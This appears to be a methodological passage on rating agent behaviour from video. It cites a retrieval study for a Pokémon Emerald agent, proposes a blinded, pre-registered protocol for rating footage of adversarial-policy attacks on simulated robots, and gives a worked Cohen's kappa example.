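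Some behaviours are hard to define in code, so researchers may need people to rate them. *ASH* (2026), which does not study attacks, describes a system that searches internet videos for footage to train an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Emerald*. In a blind evaluation, annotators judged 800 videos, the top 20 from each of four retrieval methods for each of 10 stretches of play. They labelled each video as relevant or not and ranked the methods' choices. They labelled 94 per cent of the system's choices as relevant, compared with 8 per cent of randomly chosen videos. The 20 videos retrieved for one stretch of play are probably similar, so the sample contains less independent information than its size suggests.

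A similar procedure for attack footage is a proposal here, not an established method. It could work as follows:

1. The researchers publish a log of every evaluation game, with the result, the random seed, the victim's checkpoint and the attack.
2. Before anyone watches the games, a program randomly selects 100 from the log, including games the attacker lost.
3. The researchers define each behaviour in advance. For a fall, they could borrow MJTag's rule that a robot has fallen if its torso tilts by more than 70 degrees or its pelvis drops below 0.5 metres.
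4. Two raters label the games separately, without knowing the name of the attack or its win rate.

The researchers should also report how much the raters agree beyond chance, because the raw percentage of agreement can sound more impressive. Suppose each rater labels 80 of the 100 games "no contact before the fall", and they give the same label in 90 games. Two raters who applied these labels at random, at the same rates, would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

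Hiding the names of the attacks won't always keep the raters blind, since anyone who has seen the 2019 videos will recognise an adversary lying on the ground. Choosing raters who are new to the subject would reduce this problem.

The same footage could test whether people can rank attacks by watching them. Researchers could take attacks with known win rates against the same victim, choose clips of each at random, cut the clips before the outcome becomes clear, and ask raters which opponent the victim will find harder to beat. If the raters' rankings matched the measured win rates for many victims, the objection that viewers can't see how difficult an opponent is would be much weaker.
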